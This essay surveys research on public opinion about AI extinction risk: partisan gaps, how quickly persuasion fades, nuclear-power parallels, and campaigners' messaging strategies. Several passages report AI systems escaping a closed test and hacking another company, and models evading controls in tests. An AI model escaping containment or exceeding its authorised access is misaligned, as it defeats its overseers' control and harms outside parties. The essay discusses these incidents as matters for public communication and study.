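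Democrats trust some AI regulators more than others. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States. A Democrat might therefore regard the same technology as more dangerous under Trump than under a government they trust, without following anyone's cue.

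This explains the slow shift between 2023 and 2025 better than the jump in 2026. Democrats were already much more distrustful of the government than Republicans in February 2026, yet in June the parties were only five points apart on whether AI was advancing too quickly. Some event after June must have widened the gap, and distrust may have strengthened its effect. For example, a Democrat who hears the president call the danger a hoax has a new reason to think nobody is managing it.

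Competition with China is probably part of the explanation too. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September Politico poll which found that Americans broadly recognised serious risks from advanced AI, but that many, particularly Trump's voters, also wanted to stay ahead of other countries. Someone may believe AI is dangerous and still oppose a slowdown because China might not slow down as well.

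That would help explain why more Republicans say AI is moving too fast (54% in the AP-NORC poll) than want companies to stop or slow down (41% in the CBS News poll). It can't explain the whole party gap, because Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious even when they weren't asked to weigh those risks against anything.

An experiment could help separate the explanations. Researchers could show people the same warning and randomly attribute it to a Democrat, a Republican or nobody, then tell half of each group that China had agreed to the same limits. If Republicans responded mainly to the speaker's party, party cues would be the better explanation, and if they responded mainly to the news about China, competition with China would be. To test distrust, researchers could also vary who would enforce the limits.

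### Where the parties still agree

Many Republicans want AI to develop more slowly, despite Trump's opposition to a slowdown. In both the AP-NORC poll and the October YouGov poll, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters, including majorities in every group, preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China.

Republicans and Democrats are also about equally likely to say the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, according to Labow. They disagree more about protecting the environment and competing with other countries.

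Party differences over AI can shrink as well as grow. Among the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues, Republican support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, while Democratic support rose from 75% to 84%. The gap halved from 32 points to 16 in a year when people across the country were hearing much more about AI. Officials from the two parties already held similar views about most of AI's risks and benefits, and disagreed mainly about policy.

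## Do changes of mind last?

When a message changes people's opinions, about half of the effect usually disappears within days or weeks, and some of the rest can last for months. Little is known about whether this is true of warnings about AI, because researchers have rarely followed up with the people who read or heard them.

A change of mind can last in three ways. A person may keep a belief, the public may keep the same average level of concern, or a belief may survive when acting on it means giving something up. Suppose Marta, the hypothetical bookkeeper who raised her estimate of the chance of extinction to one in ten, has forgotten about it a year later, but her neighbour has become worried instead. The average level of concern would be the same even though Marta's belief didn't last. If she still held the belief, a well-paid job offer from an AI company would test how much she was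 willing to give up for it.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, re-interviewed participants in 18 experiments about ten days after they had seen a message. Most of the experiments concerned American politics. On average, each effect was about half its original size at the second interview.

That average could mean that everyone kept half of their change of mind, or that half the people kept all of it and the others went back to their old view.

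Information lasted longer than framing, which Coppock explains with a simple model of how people answer a survey question:

opinion = (weight 1 × consideration 1) + (weight 2 × consideration 2) + …

Framing changes how much weight people give to things they already care about, while information gives them something new to consider. A parent who reads about AI and children may give the subject more weight until something else takes their attention. If the same parent learns that AI agents have hacked a company, they may still know it next month. Real messages usually do some of both.

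Newspaper opinion pieces contain plenty of information, and their effects have lasted fairly well. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned more than 3,500 Americans to read either one of five libertarian articles or nothing. The articles took two to four minutes to read and moved opinions on their subjects by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and little more had faded by day 30.

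This pattern surprised Coppock and colleagues. At the rate they observed, about 5 points of a 10-point effect would remain after 30 days, compared with only 1.25 if the effect halved every ten days. Perhaps part of the initial effect came from having just read the article, while the rest was a real change of opinion.

Later messages can also undo earlier ones. In experiments published in 2010, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people heard competing messages days or weeks apart, most were influenced more by the later one. People who thought carefully about the first message were more likely to keep the opinion they had formed. A reader who becomes concerned about AI risk by working through the arguments may therefore stay concerned longer than someone who has only seen a headline.

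The influence of signals from political parties fades too. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, found that about half of the influence of party cues remained after three days. If Republicans became calmer about AI because President Trump dismissed the danger, a single remark probably wouldn't have kept them calm for long, but politicians repeat their messages, which could renew the effect.

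### Changes that lasted for months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is one of the best-known studies of lasting persuasion. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence tailored to their particular beliefs. A control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

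*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers said the corrected results had the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The main analyses of the corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people, but only the first of the two experiments, with 748 people, included the later interviews. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

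Conversations about political issues have also had lasting effects, though these were much smaller after many months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed up British adults a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, then contacted participants again five to ten months later.

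| Study | What people saw | Time until follow-up | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and Hewitt | Party cues | 3 days | About half |
| Coppock | Messages in 18 experiments | About 10 days | About half |
| Coppock and colleagues | Newspaper opinion pieces | 30 days | About half |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Conversation with AI about politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
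| Costello and colleagues | Conversation with AI about a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Still present |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with AI about politics | Median of 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with a person about politics | Median of 10 months | 5%, too little to detect |

Among the 2,782 people who returned ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person from 7.3 to 0.4. People who only wanted to please the researchers would be unlikely to remember the desired answer for that long, so the remaining effect is probably genuine.

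A specific fact that undermines a conspiracy theory may be easier to retain than an opinion on a policy that people keep arguing about. The conspiracy study also ended after two months, so its effect could have faded later. The case for AI risk resembles both subjects because it includes memorable facts, such as the Hugging Face break-in, but ends in a disputed forecast.

Repeating a message may do little to offset fading, at least when the persuasion is covert. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI covertly argued against participants' views on a universal basic income. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, with no clear sign that the effect grew over time. A single open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much. News coverage resembles the open conversation in that people know they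 are hearing about AI risk, but most coverage doesn't answer their individual objections.

### Who went back to ask about AI risk?

The main experiments on extinction arguments don't report re-interviewing participants weeks or months later. These experiments include the largest, by Hoes and Gilardi, as well as Johanna's and the polls by AI Impacts. Kestin and Soares collected no personally identifiable information at their Harvard event, so the attendees would be hard to trace. Field proposed tracking experts' views over time, but his survey measured the effects of its texts in one sitting.

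Some researchers have interviewed the same people more than once without testing a particular warning. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did so over four months in 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute re-interviewed experts and superforecasters after most of a year. Their results show that individual views change, but not how long the effect of an argument lasts.

The other persuasion studies allow a rough guess at how much of a change would last. Attendees at Harvard who had heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average. If that effect faded like the effect of the opinion pieces, about 6 points would remain after a month. If it faded like the effect of the political conversations with AI, fewer than 2 points would remain after ten months. Any part of the increase that came from wanting to please the speaker would probably vanish sooner.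 But someone who left the talk curious and started reading about AI might become more worried over time.

### Why concern about extinction fell and recovered

Across the whole population, worry about extinction has been less stable than general concern about AI. In YouGov's polls, worry about extinction fell ten points between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered by mid-2025. In Pew's surveys, general concern stayed near its new level throughout.

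Concern about extinction had fallen by only three points by November 2023, which could be chance, and most of the decline came over the following year. The simplest explanation is that the effect of the spring 2023 warnings faded, but the timing doesn't fit well, since the effects in the experiments usually faded fastest in the first days or weeks. Continued news coverage may have delayed the fading by reminding people of the danger.

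Declining attention would also explain why general concern about AI held up. People who stop seeing articles about extinction have few other reminders of it, but they may still use AI at work, see AI-generated images online and hear friends worry about their jobs. To test this explanation properly, researchers would need to compare the polls with monthly counts of news stories about extinction, excluding other AI news.

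Wording is less likely to explain the fall in concern, because YouGov's question barely changed. Differences between samples or surveys could account for some of the fall. One unusual poll can't explain all of it, because concern was almost as low in March 2025 as at the end of 2024.

People may also have become used to AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average score for negative attitudes to AI fell from 3.45 to 3.17 and their score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65, while they reported becoming more dependent on it. This group is too small to represent the public, and Pew found no similar decline in general concern. Getting used to AI also can't by itself explain why concern about extinction recovered.

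Most of the recovery took place between March and June 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, so the famous incidents of 2026 came too late to explain that part of it. Over roughly the same period, Americans became more likely to tell YouGov that AI would affect society negatively. The recovery may therefore have been part of a wider loss of goodwill towards AI, rather than a response to new arguments about extinction. But Pew's measure of general concern didn't rise at the same time, which weakens this explanation.

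The incidents of summer 2026 may have made more people think of AI as a possible cause of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory has continued to ask Americans for the three likeliest causes of human extinction, without mentioning AI. In its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, about a quarter of 300 respondents named AI or something similar, such as robots. In a later survey, after the incidents, 34% did. The Observatory suggests that faster AI progress, "rogue AI" incidents and media attention may explain the increase, but acknowledges that it has few earlier surveys for comparison. People who name AI may still consider extinction very unlikely.

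### Nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Opinion about nuclear power gives some idea of how long fear of a technology can last. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Those who saw AI as riskier, less predictable and more likely to affect them had a stronger preference for regulation that put safety ahead of innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg note that views on regulating nuclear energy have also responded strongly to perceived risks and major events.

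The Fukushima disaster in March 2011 immediately and sharply reduced support for nuclear energy. Within weeks, WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries what they thought of nuclear energy and what they had thought before the disaster. Support had fallen from 57% to 49% overall, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. The earlier figures relied on people's memories, so they may be less accurate than a poll taken beforehand.

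Public support for nuclear power in Japan took more than a decade to recover. In February 2023, the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found that 51% of Japanese voters favoured restarting idle reactors and 42% opposed it, the first time since the disaster that supporters had outnumbered opponents. The question was about restarting existing plants, so the 51% isn't directly comparable with the 62% who remembered supporting nuclear energy before Fukushima.

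In the United States, by contrast, Gallup found that support for nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 57% in 2012 and 44% in 2016, then recovered to 61% by 2025. Much of the fall came several years after Fukushima, when cheap oil and gas may have made nuclear power seem less necessary, so the accident probably doesn't explain all of it.

Policies can last longer than the fear that produced them. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, about 80% of Italian voters backed the main anti-nuclear proposals in a referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Its government later tried to revive nuclear power, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima. When it shut its last three reactors in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought this was a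 mistake.

The comparison between nuclear power and AI has limits. Chernobyl and Fukushima were disasters that people could see and investigate, whereas an AI takeover has never happened. AI also becomes much more capable each year, which reactors didn't, so it may keep producing new reasons for alarm before the old ones fade. And many people use AI directly every day and notice its benefits as well as its faults.

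### People whose views changed again

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have both found reasons for hope since they became alarmed in 2023. In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people might be able to live with superintelligence if they could give it something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. But in October he signed the statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In December he told CNN that he was probably more worried than he had been two years earlier, because AI had progressed even faster than he expected.

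Hinton had found a possible way to avoid disaster, but he didn't say that anyone knew how to build such an instinct into AI. So he had mostly changed his emphasis. A news report that covered only the August speech could have made him look like a convert to optimism.

Bengio seems to have changed his beliefs more. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had grown considerably. But he too had signed the statement against superintelligence the previous October, so his greater confidence in a technical solution hadn't led him to support rapid development.

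Hope for a solution can leave the overall risk almost unchanged. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, then learns of a method that would cut it to 5% if companies used it. If they think there is only a one in ten chance of that happening, the overall risk is still 18.5%:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5%

Some people have lowered their estimates of AI risk because they thought the warnings were working, not because they had decided the original danger was imaginary. Three concerned participants did this in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate.

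Elon Musk is harder to classify. He signed the March 2023 pause letter, but he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. When he introduced xAI in July, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November. In March 2024 Musk still put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10% or 20%, and in September 2026 he agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace.

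Judging by these statements, Musk still believed in the danger. He may have changed strategy after concluding that a pause would fail and that he should compete instead. But he had founded the company before the letter appeared, so he may have planned all along to both call for a pause and compete. A critic could also say that he wanted rivals to stop while he caught up. His public estimates of the risk are consistent with all three explanations, so they can't settle which is right.

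People can keep a belief but not act on it because of what they would lose. A researcher who believes AI is dangerous may stay at an AI company for the salary, or because they think they can make its products safer. Jacob Coxon still held his belief after losing his Anthropic shares, but the colleagues who stayed had not necessarily changed their minds.

### From concern to action

Most concern about AI hasn't turned into a political priority. In Jain's poll of American voters, far more people expected extinction than named AI as one of their top two issues. In a discussion of the results, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger would stay theoretical for voters until they saw its effects in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs feared that this would take a crisis. The two also noted that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing,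 where AI is already used most.

Jain compared this with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. AI's low ranking today therefore doesn't mean it will stay low. However, the court's decision changed the law immediately, while AI's effects may spread too gradually to produce a similar reaction.

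Small actions, such as signing the petitions that Hackenburg and colleagues used, are easier to produce than lasting commitments. In a separate fundraising experiment, the same researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who talked to a persuasive AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

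These experiments weren't about AI risk, but they show why a burst of signatures or donations after a warning isn't good evidence of a lasting movement. A donor who gives once may still have helped, but to tell whether support lasts, researchers would have to check whether the same people acted again without a new appeal.

Trippenbach and colleagues say films can help mobilise the public, giving examples such as *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary about climate change. They also say campaigners need to mobilise at least some groups, so a movement might succeed even if most people never rank AI among their priorities.

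A few people have already made considerable personal sacrifices over AI risk. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing towards more powerful AI. His protest showed how strongly he felt, but it is weak evidence of how many people share his view.

Career changes involve more people and usually require a longer commitment. The number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from a few hundred in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to an estimate by the researcher Stephen McAleese. Not all of them had changed their minds about AI, since some were already worried and could finally find a paid job in the field. Other people outside the field may have been worried for just as long and still be looking for a job in it.

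## What does the evidence imply for communicating AI risk?

The best way to communicate AI risk depends on who is listening and what the speaker wants them to do. Warnings about harms close to home seem more likely to get the public to act, while some politicians have backed safety measures after hearing arguments about extinction. Both findings are tentative, because campaigners usually count how many people they reach and seldom measure whether anyone changes their mind.

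### Strategies in use

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, states the extinction case as bluntly as it can. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) aimed to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. It argued that other groups privately agreed but said something milder in public, and that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them. Above all, it thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that AI could kill everyone, including their own children. It accepted that it might lose some invitations by being blunt.

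MIRI's largest effort so far has been the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. Interviews with its authors drew millions of views, and members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Still, MIRI (2025) thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence, and wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

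MIRI has since broadened its approach. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots. MIRI hopes that people who come for those subjects will become interested in the long-term danger. In 2024 MIRI chose not to invest in protests, but it now asks people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same.

PauseAI, an international campaign group, has concentrated on building a protest movement. About 300 people came to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur. Noah Wilson, who favours mass outreach, gives the usual reason for this strategy, that governments have acted on great dangers only after public opinion forced them to. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that AI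 safety campaigners may not get what they want without a broader base.

In a randomised trial in Britain, reported in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, people who read an article about disruptive climate protests were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem and slightly more likely to support green policies. They were no more concerned about climate change, and fewer of them called themselves environmentalists. If AI protests worked the same way, they could raise the low salience of AI risk but might make some people less willing to identify with the movement.

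Other groups lead with harms that have already happened. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, is running an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" featuring Megan Garcia, who sued technology companies after her teenage son's suicide and later settled (The National, 2026). The institute also wants to ban superintelligence.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, hopes that specific cases of harm can start a larger movement. Its example, in a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, is Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The article credits the outcry over his arrest with bans on the technology in cities such as San Francisco, but San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, about eight months before the arrest. His case is therefore a poor example of one injustice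 changing the law.

The last strategy is to approach officials directly. Gabriel Alfour devised the campaign group ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so campaigners should simply inform them and worry less about seeming respectable. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits three ControlAI staff with persuading more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. That is a lot for three people, but some of the politicians may have agreed already, and a public statement commits them to less than a vote does.

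*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also argues for meeting officials. Its author counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, but only about three who have reached Level 3 on the essay's awareness scale, which starts at Level 0. These are one campaigner's judgements, though readers can easily check the count of public remarks.

### Extinction or nearer harms?

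The best evidence for leading with nearer harms comes from a trial Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. According to the entrepreneur's essay, 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, and the researchers compared their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index, at 100, while job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of people willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

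When Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to rank messages, jobs came first, but environmental harm wasn't among the six themes. Advice to lead with "nearer harms" is therefore too broad to be useful, because a campaigner would still have to decide which harm to choose, and the answer may differ between countries.

An American poll taken about two weeks before that ranking had a different result, but it was also about a different question. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 2,000 adults rated reasons not to develop advanced AI, and the highest-rated concerned extinction, human enfeeblement and concentration of power. The institute had first described superhuman AI to respondents and then asked whether anyone should build it, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would move people to act. Someone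 could think extinction is the best reason not to build superintelligence and still be more likely to sign a petition about children.

The entrepreneur also compares PauseAI's 300 protesters with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition that stopped a data centre project in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison is weaker evidence, because signing a petition takes far less time than marching. The residents also had a specific decision to influence, which people worried about extinction rarely have.

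The case for emphasizing nearer harms to get the public to act is fairly strong in Britain and weaker in the United States. It doesn't apply to lawmakers, because these studies didn't test them and because they can respond to a warning by proposing a law.

### Fear or hope?

Hope about AI and hope about reducing its dangers can affect people's views differently. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation. But in Johanna's experiment, an article about promising efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe raised support for a regulator about as much as a frightening one did.

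A speaker who wants regulation can therefore offer hope that it will work, but praising AI itself may weaken the case. Fear may still work better when the goal is drastic action, since Johanna's frightening article won the most support for a pause. Both experiments used American participants. They tested only a few texts, and neither directly compared the two kinds of hope.

MIRI's message already combines fear and hope. It says the default outcome is lethal but that humanity can still stop.

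### One side or both?

A one-sided warning probably has a larger immediate effect than one that includes counterarguments. In AI Impacts' small poll of Americans, most of the 40 people who also read counterarguments lowered their estimates of the danger. But listeners will probably hear the counterarguments eventually, and people who hear competing messages weeks apart tend to side with the later one. A speaker who raises the best objection and answers it at least gives the audience a reply to remember.

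The evidence for covering both sides is thin. Engagious's second script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and worked better on American focus groups than the first, but other parts of the script had changed too. The case is better for technical audiences, who are likely to know the objections already. MIRI values arguing with them partly because it can expose MIRI's own mistakes. It also considers technical people the least likely to be swayed later by a charismatic opposing campaign.

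### Who should speak?

Americans say they trust scientists more than companies. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 69% said they would trust sources including AI researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety, and far fewer said they would trust company leaders. But people's trust in a type of speaker doesn't show that the speaker changes their minds.

Company insiders are good at attracting attention, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) observed in *AISN #81* after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They can also describe things that outsiders can't see. An employee's report that nobody was watching an AI agent overnight is evidence, unlike an estimate of the probability of extinction, which is an opinion that many colleagues may not share.

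The argument for local and religious voices comes mostly from research on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies of elections, starting in the 1940s, which found that personal contact with respected members of a community strongly influenced how people voted. MIRI also has the impression that people take the danger from AI more seriously when they hear about it through channels they already trust. Researchers could test this by showing people the same warning, randomly attributed to a scientist, a pastor, a mayor or a former AI company employee.

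### Broad reach or long conversations?

Short messages reach more people, but their effects are easy to exaggerate. In Wilson's pilot study, 100 people read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said afterwards that it had made them more concerned. Wilson asked how much the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their concern before and after. He had no control group, and 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and family. The study suggests that people can read such a text in three minutes, but it is weak evidence of how the text affects their beliefs.

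There is better evidence for long conversations. Chatbots that talked to British adults for about seven minutes persuaded many more of them to sign petitions, though none of the petitions concerned extinction. Whether adverts or conversations persuade more people depends on how many people each reaches and what share of them it persuades, and campaigners rarely have both numbers. If an advert reaches a million people and persuades one in a thousand, it persuades 1,000 people. If volunteers hold 2,000 conversations and persuade one person in ten, they persuade 200. But if the advert persuades only one in 10,000, it persuades 100 people, half as many as the volunteers.

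MIRI tries to use short messages to lead people to longer ones, hoping that someone who sees a television interview will look up a book or website and then follow MIRI's news. In November 2026 it launched a video advert for cinemas, whose slogan was the web address "do not accept". Its chief executive complained that "the public never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence. But rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, points out that the advert neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would be dangerous. Viewers already agree that extinction would be bad, so without that explanation they have little reason to look up the argument. A commenter replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. If so, the advert may work better for rallying people who already sympathise than for introducing the idea to others.

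### Is it honest to lead with a lesser worry?

A campaigner who fears extinction can honestly talk about jobs if they also worry about jobs and the policy they propose would help with them. Such a campaigner might visit Marta, the hypothetical bookkeeper, and talk about the invoices her employer has handed to software. If they then asked her to sign a petition against superintelligence that would do nothing for bookkeepers, they would be using her worry to win support for something else. She can decide for herself if the petition would protect her job and the campaigner also mentions their fear of extinction.

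*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. The letter expresses disagreement with people who fear extinction, but respect for those who say so sincerely. Its objection is a good one when researchers choose a worry only because it scores well. But message testing can also show which true statements people misunderstand, and AI companies test their advertising too. Whether campaigners tested a message matters less than whether they would still stand by it if the audience knew why they had chosen it. MIRI did well by this standard when it publicly explained why AI StopWatch covers jobs.

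Honesty about uncertainty is harder for a group that feels almost certain. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that people "deserve to hear, honestly" what preventing extinction would take. If he believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, softening the claim would misrepresent his view. But listeners should also learn that the typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at around 5%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten but says it "will" happen, because that sounds stronger, is being dishonest.

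Speakers lose trust when their predictions fail, especially if they sounded sure. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be careful, someone whose confident predictions come true 80% of the time, or an alarmist, whose confident predictions come true only 20% of the time. After one failed prediction, the listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker is careful falls from 50% to 20%, and after a second it falls to 6%. If the speaker had instead given the event a 30% chance, the listener would have expected it not to happen, and the speaker would have lost little trust when it didn't.

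Some people avoid this problem by predicting the outcome but not the steps towards it. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* called that a "cop-out", and another replied that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. The analogy is only partly fair, because climate scientists can check their models against long temperature records, and no such record exists for superintelligence. A warning about AI can still include something to check, such as whether models will keep evading controls in tests over the next year.

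### One claim for two audiences

Here is a claim about AI risk in plain form:

> In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test and hacked another company. AI companies can't yet reliably keep such systems within the limits they set. If much more capable systems escaped, they might cause a catastrophe, though experts disagree about how likely that is. Independent evaluators should test new systems before release.

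For an engineer who is hopeful about AI, it could become:

> If you want to give AI agents important work, you need to know they'll stay within their limits. AI companies can't yet reliably ensure that. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test and hacked another company. A much more capable system that escaped might cause a catastrophe, though experts disagree about how likely that is. Independent evaluators should test each new system before release.

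For a sceptic who thinks AI is mostly hype:

> You can worry about what a computer program can do without thinking it's intelligent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its software had got out of a closed test and hacked another company. The companies selling these programs can't yet reliably keep them within set limits. If much more capable programs got out, they might cause a catastrophe, though experts disagree about how likely that is. Someone other than the seller should test each new program before release.

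The engineer already expects AI to be powerful, so the first rewrite opens with control, which is the point in doubt. It describes the break-in as a failed test, the kind of evidence engineers use every day. It also presents evaluation as a condition for using AI well, so the engineer can agree without giving up any optimism.

The sceptic doubts that AI can do much, so the second rewrite begins with something AI has done. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since 1956 and doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. A sceptic who agrees with her might stop reading at the word "AI", so the rewrite uses "software" and "program" instead. The phrase "someone other than the seller" appeals to distrust of companies, but it describes the same independent evaluators.

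Both versions keep the sentence about catastrophe, though the sceptic will probably find it the least convincing, because removing it would change what the message claims. Both also keep the experts' disagreement, and neither relies on a famous name, since readers can judge the break-in for themselves. The two versions don't contradict each other. Neither has been tested for whether it persuades its intended reader. A trial should also show each version to the other audience and include the plain original, which may work just as well.

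### Is raising alarm the right aim?

Some people who take AI seriously think campaigners should spend less effort on alarm and more on preparing society. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, to pursue this approach. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to bring broad benefits. In their view, the institutions that slow AI's effects on society provide stability but need serious reform. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so making models safe or restricting access can't be the only defence. They say the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

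Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and critics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the critics about the delay, but they also want to ask how to make drug testing faster without making it unsafe. They accept that slowing AI can provide more time. But they think people who defend existing institutions for their own sake also block progress, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

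In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is suing AI companies over copyright, considers an AI disaster plausible. But he says stories of rogue AIs designing a supervirus are mainly a "vessel for fear" and don't point to realistic policies. A story about a hospital losing its computer network would at least suggest what to fix.

The main objection is that nobody can recover from extinction. Backup systems might limit the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack, but they wouldn't help much against a superintelligence that could defeat every defence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why some people believe it, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

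If AI can soon automate AI research, it might improve faster than institutions can adapt. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test repeatedly whether it can. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. If later agents succeed, the case for slowing development will become stronger. Meanwhile, campaigners who disagree about the risk of extinction could still ask for some of the same things, such as better-defended hospitals and power grids, and governments could run drills to check whether those defences work.
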